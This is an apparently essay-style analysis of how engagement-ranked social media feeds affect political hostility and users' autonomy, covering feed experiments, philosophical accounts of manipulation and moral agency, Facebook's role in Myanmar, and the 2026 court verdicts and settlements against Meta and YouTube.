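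Milli and colleagues also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices for tweets overall, by 0.06, but preferred the chronological feed's political tweets, by 0.18. This is a fairly mild criticism of the algorithm, but it does mean that the ranking served users worse on politics by their own account, even though Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer.

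Platforms could ask users what they want and rank posts by the answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking, for each user, the ten tweets that the user rated most highly out of roughly twenty. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed at about the same level. The pool of tweets was small, and a platform could find polite posts by opponents if it looked for them. Still, what people say they want is only a proxy for what is good for them, and it doesn't account for what is good for everyone else.

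*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts in the ranked and chronological feeds of several hundred users later in 2023, when Twitter became X. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts by news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed, while posts by political activists were 27% more common and posts by entertainment accounts were 21% more common. The ranking boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

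That tilt need not come from the engagement objective. Conservative posts may have drawn more responses that summer, or the company may have favoured them. Gauthier and colleagues note that results like theirs depend partly on what a platform's owner prefers. The cause matters for assigning responsibility, because perhaps nobody intended the tilt if it came from counting replies and reshares rather than from the owner's choice.

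### What the ranking does to readers

In the largest early experiments, run during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw substantially different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Related experiments on reshared posts and like-minded sources also found no change in attitudes.

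These results count against the view that feeds are severely dividing societies, and they deserve weight because the experiments were large and randomised. But the experiments only tested turning off a ranking algorithm for people who had already been using it. They couldn't show what happens when everybody's feed changes at once and people start writing different posts.

For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that intercepted each participant's feed on X and reordered it within about three seconds. A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers classed a post as antidemocratic or hostile if it showed at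 least four of them.

In one experiment, which 727 people finished, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In a separate experiment, which 529 people finished, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed as X had arranged them. The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the extension didn't delete posts because of worries about censorship.

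Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In one experiment, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the other, those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). In answers to questions that appeared inside the feed, seeing fewer hostile posts reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100, and seeing more raised it by about 5. By the final survey the researchers could no longer detect any effect on emotions.

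Two degrees out of a hundred is a small change, though Piccardi and colleagues point out that it equals about three years of the long-run growth in hostility between American parties. They measured it the day after the study ended and can't say how long it lasts. The intervals around the estimates also come close to zero. The case for a real effect is that two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, as one would expect if hostile posts were the cause.

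Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how long people spent on X, or how often they liked or reshared posts, when their feeds were made less hostile. If that result holds up, a company could hardly defend a hostile feed by saying its business depended on it. Yet the group with fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of what they saw, against 0.74% in the control group. This difference could be chance, but managers who care about reshares would want a bigger trial before concluding that the change doesn't reduce them.

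In an exploratory analysis, they also found that hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts. Political posts as a whole did get more than non-political ones, and about a third of the political posts that participants saw before the intervention were hostile. So a feed could spread hostility by showing more politics, even if it didn't favour hostile posts over other political ones.

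Gauthier and colleagues compared ranked and chronological feeds, and found a reason why turning the algorithm off may do so little. For about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, they paid X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, and the rest the chronological one.

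Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on political views. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, because about 3,760 people started on the ranked feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one.

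Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry mainly by whom people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. A user who returns to the chronological feed still follows those accounts, so she still sees their posts. This would also explain the null results from 2020, since the people in those experiments may have chosen whom to follow under the algorithm's influence years before. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that no survey measured, such as wanting more control, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the asymmetry.

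Switching X users between ranked and chronological feeds in 2023 had no detectable effect in either direction on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties. This is harder to reconcile with the result from Piccardi and colleagues, but their intervention was much more targeted and drastic. Their browser extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, whereas turning ranking on or off changes many things about a feed by moderate amounts. A reasonable reading is that hostile posts do make people colder towards their opponents, but that the difference between the two feeds on X was too small or too mixed to have a visible effect on this over seven weeks. The evidence shows that the order of posts can change opinions and feelings, usually a little, but it doesn't support the strongest claims about algorithms radicalising whole populations.

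### Can a feed manipulate when nobody intends it?

At the end of the reranking study, 74% of participants said the browser extension hadn't affected their experience on X. Many critics who call feeds manipulative mean that a system is influencing people without their noticing and profiting from it.

Most philosophers would hesitate to call this manipulation, because they think manipulation requires intent. In an influential 1996 account, Robert Noggle defined it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from the standards that the manipulator thinks they should meet. An engineer who set out to show people what interests them made no such attempt.

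Steering somebody doesn't require that sort of intention. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes a recommender as an agent that chooses what to show a user, receives a reward that depends on her response, updates its model and chooses again. If the reward is a click, the program can get it by offering something she will enjoy, applying social pressure, misleading her with a headline or making her watch an advertisement before she can go on. Only the first is clearly good for her, but the reward is the same for all four. Burr and colleagues call such programs agents but take no position on whether they are moral agents.

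If steering can include deception and pressure that no person planned, manipulation may not need an intention either. *Manipulative Machines*, a 2022 chapter by Pepp and colleagues, defends this view, and Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives a short version. In their example, an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to find videos and advertisements that interest people. After training, it shows Americans of all political views extremist videos calling for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic and others are horrified, but both groups keep watching and some of them buy guns. The engineer didn't foresee this, but it still seems right to say that something manipulated the horrified viewers.

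Counting any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making as manipulation would give this result without requiring intention, but it would include too much. Daniel, another of their characters, is three months sober after leaving a relationship built on drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger hasn't manipulated him, even though seeing the stranger's face bypassed his reason.

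Pepp and colleagues therefore add that a thing's behaviour counts as manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence people in that way. The stranger would look the same whatever effect the face had on Daniel, but the algorithm shows the extremist videos because similar videos have kept people watching.

This account gives the right answer in many cases. Suppose the woman sees a neighbourhood quarrel at the top of a chronological feed because somebody posted it a minute ago. It may keep her up just as late, but it isn't there because of its effect on her. A ranked feed shows her the same quarrel because quarrels hold her attention. Some orchids resemble female wasps so closely that male wasps try to mate with them and carry off pollen. The flowers have that shape because it fooled wasps in the past, so on this account an orchid could manipulate a wasp. That seems acceptable,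 as long as we don't conclude that the orchid is to blame. Manipulation, on this account, doesn't require moral agency, so showing that a feed manipulates people would not show that it can do wrong.

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) thinks Pepp and colleagues are moving in the right direction but doubts that their condition is usable, because it is often impossible to explain why a deep neural network produced a particular output. If the charge of manipulation depends on such an explanation, a company could escape the charge by running a system that nobody understands.

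That is too pessimistic about one part of the explanation. We can know that engineers trained the network to increase viewing time, and that it shows what it shows partly for that reason, without reading its internal workings. The difficulty is that this is true of everything in the feed. The message from the woman's old friend also appears because the program predicts that it will hold her attention. The quarrel and the message differ in whether they give her a reason to stay or bypass her reasons for going to bed, and we can't learn that from the training objective.

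Graff's own proposal is that influence is wrongful if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could have refrained from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. This test doesn't depend on intention or explanation. For Graff, autonomy means roughly being the author of one's own life. It requires that a person be able to act for good reasons and that her choices fit reasonably well with her own commitments and plans.

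Graff's example shows why the second condition is necessary. Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Her feed shows her one photo after another of friends at parties, and she begins to feel that her life is dull. Then it shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. The algorithm has learned that people like her click on such advertisements in that mood, at that time of day. Going to a concert with a friend is a good reason to go out, so Alice isn't being irrational, and one concert does her no harm. But if this happens every week, her evenings will reflect what the algorithm has learned about her moods more than what she had decided to do with them.

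On this view the wrong is a kind of negligence, and nobody has to prove that harm followed. Someone who knowingly exposes workers to asbestos has wronged them even if none falls ill. A platform can likewise wrong Alice without knowing about her French, because it can predict that a system built to exploit passing moods will pull many people away from their plans.

This argument is hard to limit to feeds. A pub that stays open late and a series that ends every episode on a cliffhanger also put people's plans at predictable risk, and their owners and writers could choose to avoid this. In reply to a related worry, that people are often not fully autonomous anyway, Graff says that autonomy comes in degrees and that feeds add to the ordinary risks by detecting and targeting individual weaknesses. This is a plausible difference between a feed and a pub, though a barman may also know his regulars'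 weaknesses. The question then becomes how large the added risk is, which Graff illustrates with examples but does not measure.

The experiments provide only some of the missing evidence. Milli and colleagues showed that the algorithm promotes political posts that users would rather not see. Gauthier and colleagues showed that it changes whom people follow and what they think, but people can also change their minds because they have heard a good argument. Neither study measured whether people were living less by their own plans.

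Recommendations can even help someone work out what her plans are. Brown argues that feeds often keep people from what they want on reflection, because clicks show what a person did, not whether she is glad she did it. But Brown also thinks a recommendation can prompt her to ask who she is, as a friend's remark about her career might. This would work best if she could see why the system suggested something and tell it to stop.

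Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, argue that noticing what matters is a moral skill that people acquire by practice, much as a mechanic learns to see that a gear is worn. A babysitter who stares at her phone all evening has been negligent even if the child slept soundly. Schuster and Lazar worry that people who let a program direct their attention may get less practice at directing it themselves, a loss that neither engagement figures nor users' ratings would reveal. The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence about hostility. But if they are right, a feed that cannot make moral judgements could gradually weaken its users' ability to make them.

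Pepp and colleagues call the algorithm a manipulator, while Graff thinks the label doesn't matter, but both place the duty on companies. Pepp and colleagues say that companies must take appropriate precautions before they release such systems, and Graff holds companies culpable for risks that they knew about or should have known about. Under List's knowledge condition, a company might still argue that it couldn't have found out what its ranking did to people. That argument is hard to accept from a firm that tests its feeds on its users all the time, when six academics with no access to X's systems could measure an effect in ten days with a browser extension.

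## Facebook in Myanmar: can a feed be blamed for spreading hatred?

People in Myanmar kept warning Facebook's managers that something was going wrong there. Critics of engagement ranking often cite the country because years of hatred on Facebook preceded mass killings that United Nations investigators wanted prosecuted as genocide. The historian Yuval Noah Harari goes further than most critics, arguing that the algorithms themselves were among the culprits.

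### Warnings and violence, 2011 to 2018

The Rohingya are a largely Muslim minority in western Myanmar. The country is mostly Buddhist and denies most of them citizenship. The army drove about 200,000 of them into Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, before phones could show a social media feed.

Facebook arrived in Myanmar in 2011. Two Rohingya women who later sued its parent company, Meta, allege that it arranged for phone companies to preload the app, which gave tens of millions of people access. They also allege that people could post in Burmese but could report a dangerous post only through an English-language form. The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in their case, *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), starts from these allegations without deciding whether they are true.

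In July 2014 a false story spread on Facebook that a Muslim shop owner in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee. Wirathu, a nationalist monk with a large following, shared it, and two people died in the riots that followed. Reuters later reported that Facebook had only one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014, a contractor in Dublin, and that a second started in early 2015. That same year, David Madden, a technology entrepreneur working in Myanmar, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the company risked playing the role radio had in the Rwandan genocide.

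On 25 August 2017 Rohingya militants attacked about thirty police posts. The army responded with killings, mass rape and arson across northern Rakhine State, and nearly 725,000 people fled to Bangladesh within about a year. The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar gave 10,000 deaths as a conservative estimate and called for the prosecution of senior generals. The mission's 2018 report described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The report also called the company's response slow and ineffective.

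Facebook removed the accounts of the army's commander-in-chief in August 2018. That autumn BSR, a consultancy the company had hired to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, concluded that people were using the platform to spread hate and cause harm. Facebook then admitted that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform "to foment division and incite offline violence".

### How much the feed added

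There is overwhelming evidence that people used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, and that the company had warnings and far too few reviewers. It is harder to show how many more people saw the hatred because of how Facebook ranked posts, and harder still to show what seeing it led them to do.

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) makes the fullest case that Facebook amplified hatred. It concluded that Meta had contributed substantially to the abuses and knew, or should have known, what its algorithms were doing. In a leaked internal document from 2019, employees wrote that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hateful speech flourished on the platform. Another, from 2020, concerned a video featuring Wirathu, whom Facebook had banned two years earlier. More than 70% of the video's views came from people who had watched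 something else and then had it suggested to them by the software.

The first document is about Facebook in general. The second is direct evidence of amplification in Myanmar, but it concerns one video and was written three years after the expulsions. The change of weights that Facebook announced in January 2018 came too late to explain what happened in 2017. The UN mission asked for a thorough independent study of whether posts had led to violence, and regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar. It is reasonable to infer from how the system worked that ranking spread anti-Rohingya posts in the years before the killings, but without such figures nobody can measure how much.

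Some of the hatred did not depend on ranking. In September 2017, chain messages on Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service, warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, and others warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhists. People forwarded these messages by hand. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that the army was behind such messages, and that as many as 700 people had worked on its secret propaganda operation. They built up pages about pop stars and other celebrities, then used them to spread hatred.

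The army's part was therefore different in kind from the feed's. Officers planned the propaganda, and soldiers burned the villages under orders. The expulsions of 1978 and 1991 show that the army could do this without Facebook. The feed more likely made civilians readier to join in or approve. The generals can be fully to blame, and Facebook managers who ignored warnings can be to blame as well.

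### Where the lawsuits stand

The two women filed their claim in 2021 on behalf of Rohingya refugees and asked for at least $150 billion. They argued that Facebook was a defective product and that Meta had been negligent in designing it. The Ninth Circuit illustrated their theory with two posts, a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and false claims about Rohingya plots against Buddhists. Under that theory, the feed would spread the second post and encourage its author to write more like it.

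A federal judge dismissed the case because the women had missed a two-year deadline. At the appeal hearing in December 2024, according to Law360's *Doe v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the judges doubted that women fleeing genocide could have investigated Facebook's role and called a lawyer. But on 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected the claims without ruling on the deadline. It relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law that stops courts from treating an internet company as the publisher of other people's posts. Under the court's earlier decisions, matching users with posts counts as publishing.

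The judges also considered the system neutral on its face, since nothing in the complaint suggested that it treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from any others. The women had claimed only that hatred gets more responses, not that Meta preferred it. Neutrality is a good defence against a charge of intending harm but a poor one against a charge of carelessness, because a rule can treat every post alike and still predictably favour some of them. A chairman who always calls on whoever shouts loudest may have no bias against quiet people's opinions, but he can predict that the meeting won't hear them.

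All three judges wrote separately that their court had read Section 230 too broadly. Two said that, without the earlier decisions, they would not have let it block these claims. According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*, the third, Ryan Nelson, distinguished modern recommendation algorithms from the one Facebook allegedly used about fifteen years ago. The law professor Eric Goldman thinks all three are mistaken. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, he argues that promoting some material over the rest is central to publishing, and that book publishers have always done it.

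In May 2026 the women's lawyers asked for a new hearing before eleven judges, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Meta was opposing the request, Curley (2026) reported on 4 June in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. Goldman points out that even if the women win on Section 230, they could still lose because of the missed deadline.

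A similar lawsuit in Kenya concerns the civil war in Ethiopia. Abrham Meareg says that in 2021 Facebook's algorithm promoted posts that called for the murder of his father, a chemistry professor, and included his father's photograph and home address. He says the company ignored requests to remove the posts. A gunman shot his father dead that October. Meareg sued in 2022, and according to the Guardian's *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026), no court had heard the case by late August 2026.

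The International Court of Justice has considered the violence itself, in a case that The Gambia brought against Myanmar. The Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) gave the date of the judgment as 19 November 2026. The following week, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul reported in *Cum răspândesc algoritmii Facebook mesajele de ură* that the court had found Myanmar responsible for genocide. The defendant was a state, so the ruling doesn't make Meta liable. No court in these cases has decided whether Facebook's feed helped to cause the violence.

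### Did the algorithms choose?

Harari, in *Nexus* (2024), objects to the wording of Facebook's admission that it didn't do enough. He argues that it describes an omission, as though users had produced the hatred and Facebook had merely been slow to clean it up. He contrasts Wirathu with another monk, the abbot Vithuddha, who sheltered more than eight hundred Muslims in his monastery and told a mob that it would have to kill him too. When such people competed for attention, Harari writes, "the algorithms were the kingmakers". He thinks the algorithms resembled newspaper editors more than printing presses, because they could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes but "decided" to spread conspiracy theories.

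He is right about the omission. The order of the posts was the company's product. If its own program was promoting posts that its reviewers should have been removing, the company did more than fail to remove them promptly.

But "decided" is too strong a word for what the program did. An editor about to put a call for murder on the front page can read it, understand what it may lead to, and leave it out even if that means fewer readers. The program could do none of this. It could have put the sermon first only in the sense that different clicks or different weights would have produced a different order. The people who set the weights, however, could have changed them because lives were in danger.

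Harari doesn't claim that the algorithms were conscious. He could reply that nobody at Facebook told them to promote hatred of the Rohingya, and that they learned from users' behaviour that hateful posts increased engagement. This is the best point in favour of his view, because it shows that the algorithms did more than carry out an order. But it doesn't show that they could have questioned the goal they were learning to serve.

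In *Attributing Responsibility to Big Tech for Mass Atrocity*, the political theorist Juan Espíndola (2024) makes the same complaint about omission, but he does not treat the algorithm as the culprit. He argues that a business that captures attention by manipulating people, and gives manipulative users an advantage, co-creates the hateful speech on its platform. He rejects the comparison of Facebook to a megaphone manufacturer whose customers use its products to insult passers-by. In his view, a company that promotes hateful speech for profit, with harm as a side effect, generally deserves more blame than one that fails to notice it, though failing to remove something very dangerous can be worse than promoting something milder.

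"Co-creator" fits the case of a campaigner who writes a vicious post because his last one did well. It fits Wirathu's case less well, because his followers were already passing his sermons around on DVDs. Espíndola's argument about knowledge is stronger. Facebook might have called the events in Myanmar unprecedented, but it could not say that about Ethiopia a few years later, when similar events had become foreseeable.

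### Evil without blame

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders offer the strongest theory on Harari's side in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They distinguish being a source of moral good or evil, which they call accountability, from being responsible for it. An agent can be accountable without having free will or a mind, and so without deserving blame. To count as an agent, a system has to meet three conditions.

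| Condition | What it requires | Feed with a fixed formula | Feed that learns from clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | changes state in response to a stimulus | yes | yes |
| Autonomy | can change state without a stimulus | yes, as posts age and drop | yes |
| Adaptability | can change the rules by which its state changes | no | yes |

The lawsuit concerns an algorithm from 2009. In 2010, Facebook's engineers said their formula multiplied how close two people were, how much weight a type of interaction carried and how recent it was. A program like this with fixed weights isn't adaptable, so the theory doesn't cover it. By 2017 Facebook's ranking relied on machine learning and would qualify. But the old formula would do as much harm as the newer system if it spread a rumour to a million people, and it is hard to see why only the newer system should be a source of evil.

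The answers also depend on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the features of a system that an observer chooses to consider. A user in Yangon who sees only her screen finds that the feed's behaviour changes, while an engineer who can inspect the training program sees one unchanging procedure for adjusting numbers. At the engineer's level, the feed may not be adaptable at all. Floridi and Sanders accept this result, but it means we must choose a level before we can say whether the feed did evil, and people who want to protect the company will choose a different level than its victims will.

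Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold that observers set on what a system does. They call an agent good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is that a feed must never recommend a call to kill people, a feed that does so once in a billion recommendations is evil, and so is one that does so every minute. Observers could instead limit the rate to, say, one such recommendation in ten million, which would distinguish the two feeds. But the feed takes no part in setting the limit and can't consider whether it is a good one.

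This has a practical advantage. Floridi and Sanders suggest that people can correct a harmful artificial agent, disconnect it from the network or delete it without first settling who was to blame. But regulators already ground aircraft with faulty parts on the same principle, without treating the aircraft as moral agents. The feed still isn't a moral agent in List's sense, and Floridi and Sanders could accept this. Much of the dispute is about whether using the term "moral agent" in their sense helps people understand what happened.

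In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson sets out five conditions for a moral action: an agent has mental states that include an intention to act, its body does something, the mental states cause this behaviour, the behaviour has an effect, and the effect is on someone who can be helped or harmed. She thinks computers can meet the last four conditions but not the first. To show why intention matters, she imagines two men, John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary and a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack doesn't, because only John formed the intention to shoot. Johnson thinks that intention comes from his freedom.

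She concludes that computers can never be moral agents on their own, but her argument doesn't rule out moral agency for every future machine. She calls human freedom mysterious and says we can't know whether unpredictable behaviour in a computer is like it. Her argument is still enough to rule out moral agency for a feed that only sorts posts by their scores.

Her positive account is more useful. She says three things combine whenever a computer system does something: what its designer intended, how it is set up to behave and what its user intends. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Nobody meant to kill that child, but the designer's and the soldiers' intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. In Myanmar, the officers who ran fake celebrity pages were users with murderous aims. Facebook's staff did not share those aims, but they had designed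 a system that would serve such aims well.

Unlike a landmine, a feed learns, so its designers may be unable to predict what it will show. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the less people can control a complex system, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for what it does. Johnson draws nearly the opposite lesson from a program that teaches itself to break into computers. She argues that people who release something they don't fully understand are taking a risk and should be careful. Her answer suits Myanmar better, at least for the years after the warnings, because Facebook could have reduced the risk by hiring reviewers or demoting suspect posts, without predicting any particular post. In *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008), a direct reply to Floridi and Sanders, Johnson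 and Keith Miller object to detaching computer systems from the people who design and use them.

Kenneth Himma sets different conditions for moral agency, but they lead to a similar verdict on the feed. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, he holds that a moral agent must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong means having moral concepts, grasping basic principles such as the wrongness of harming innocent people, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. He adds that these capacities probably require consciousness, since praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame.

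The last step is the most doubtful. If it is right, it also rules out List's companies as moral agents, since they have no feelings of their own, and only the people in them could be to blame for what happened in Myanmar. But the feed fails Himma's test whether or not consciousness is necessary, because it estimated how likely people were to comment on a call for murder without having any concept of murder.

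### When blaming the program helps the company

If the program can't deserve blame, blaming it may protect people who can. In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call one way of doing this "agency laundering". Someone launders agency, in their sense, by handing a task to a technology or process and letting it stand in the way of people who demand an account of the bad results. One of their cases is Facebook's advertising system. Reporters found in 2017 that it let advertisers target people interested in categories such as "Jew hater", which software had compiled from what users typed into their profiles.

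The charge of laundering responsibility through an algorithm fits Myanmar less neatly. In its 2018 admission, Facebook blamed people who misused the platform and its own failure to stop them, and said little about ranking. This drew attention away from the algorithm, whereas laundering would use the algorithm as cover. Harari usefully brings the algorithm back into the story, but a company could easily borrow his wording. If the algorithms decided, an executive can say that he was as surprised as anyone. The way to prevent this is to keep asking who set the objective and what they did once warned.

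A company can also lose track of responsibility without anybody meaning to hide it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost between an AI system and the organisation around it. Writing about public offices, they argue that these sinks result from design decisions and are not inevitable when AI is used. They recommend clear lines of human accountability and staff who can check that the system is working properly. If the lawsuit's account is right, Facebook's reporting form was such a sink, because a Burmese speaker who saw a call for violence had no usable way to report it, and so no employee had to decide what to do about it.

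Experiments suggest that people do blame humans less when a machine is involved. In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) report eight studies about sexist hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The researchers traced the difference to motive, since people don't think of algorithms as prejudiced.

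Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, looked at how responsible people feel themselves. They asked 274 participants to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left each person a choice of six, four, two or only one of the possible actions, and in the last emergency every action led to a crash. Those with one option felt less responsible than everyone else, while having two options instead of six made no detectable difference. Ratings of the developer's responsibility stayed about the same across the groups, so the responsibility that these supervisors no longer felt didn't pass to the people who had built the system. (The paper is inconsistent about the AI itself, reporting no change in its abstract but a significant difference in its results.)

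Neither experiment closely resembles Myanmar, since nobody in them had ignored warnings for years. Nor did either test whether calling an algorithm a culprit, as Harari does, makes people blame its owners less. The hiring studies suggest how that could happen. If a company didn't know that its program discriminated, it may be fair to feel less anger at it than at a company whose manager despises women. But once the company knows, the program's lack of prejudice does not excuse the managers who leave it running.

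## The 2026 verdicts against Meta and YouTube: what designers owe to users

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against both Meta and Google's YouTube in a lawsuit over harm to one young woman. The jury decided what Meta should have known about its own product, a question that no court reached in the Myanmar or Ethiopia cases.

### One user against the platforms

The woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., was 20 by the time of the verdict and had used both platforms since childhood. She and her mother accused Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok of intentionally hooking her as a child, according to Duffy in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*. They said she had developed anxiety, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial.

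Section 230, the law that defeated the Rohingya women's claims, made it risky to blame the videos and photographs she had seen, so her lawyers blamed the design of the platforms instead. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP lists the features at issue as infinite scroll (a feed that never ends), autoplay (the next video starts by itself), push notifications and algorithmic amplification of content.

Meta replied that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to watch content, so her complaint was really about the content. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this argument in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). She wrote that a company could be liable for a feature that impelled someone to keep watching, even if the content was harmful too. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that autoplay contributed to her addiction. Kuhl left the jury to decide whether the features or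 the content had caused the harm.

The trial lasted about seven weeks. Duffy reports that internal documents showed Meta allowing "beauty" filters, which alter a user's face, after employees and 18 experts had raised concerns about possible harm. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that social media use could be "problematic" but not "clinically addictive". A YouTube vice-president said his children used the site for hours a day and that he thought it was good for them.

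The companies mainly disputed what caused her illness. Meta blamed a difficult childhood, and YouTube said its records showed that she used the site only briefly each day. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, answered that she often watched without logging in, and that a difficult childhood only increased the companies' responsibility to her. His second answer is a good argument about what they owed her, because any company with millions of young users should expect some of them to be vulnerable, but it doesn't show that the apps made her ill.

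According to Product Law Perspective (2026), both companies also argued that no warning could have changed her behaviour. But her mother had testified that she learned of the dangers from a television programme long after her daughter started using the apps, and that she would never have given her a phone if she had known earlier. Her testimony suggests that a warning may still lead a parent to act even if the child ignores it.

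The jurors reached their verdict on the ninth day of deliberation and split 10–2 on negligence, as the legal newspaper Daily Journal reported. Their answers about Instagram are in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026):

- Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and this was a substantial factor in causing K.G.M. harm.
- Meta knew, or reasonably should have known, that Instagram was dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors, and that users would not realise it.
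- Meta failed to warn adequately when a reasonable platform would have done so, and this too was a substantial factor in her harm.

The jury found YouTube liable on the same counts. It set compensation at $3 million, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. It then added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, bringing the total to $6 million.

On 9 June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found ample evidence for both the verdict and the punitive award, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube appealed a few days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

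### From verdicts to court orders and settlements

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million under consumer protection law. The jurors found that Meta had misled the public about the risks to young users' mental health and the risk of sexual exploitation (Source NM, *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). The wrong in such a case lies in what a company says, so in principle a company could avoid it by being frank about a dangerous product without changing it.

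The state then asked a judge, Bryan Biedscheid, to rule that the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers things like polluted rivers and blocked roads. He agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) quotes him as writing that the platforms' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that damage teenagers' health and safety. He compared Meta to a factory whose pollution drifts off the site. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and, for five years, to limit teenagers' monthly use and restrict notifications, among other measures.

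The judge did not order any change to the algorithm. Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech as reasons he couldn't change the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. He identified the optimisation of engagement as the source of the nuisance, but could therefore restrict only some of the ways it reached children. Meta said it would appeal.

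Later that month, a few days into a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from American states and territories. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and that only a parent can lift either. These users can also choose a feed that no algorithm has personalised. Bansal and Hendrix note in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. A privacy researcher they spoke to pointed out that the deal does not restrict infinite scroll.

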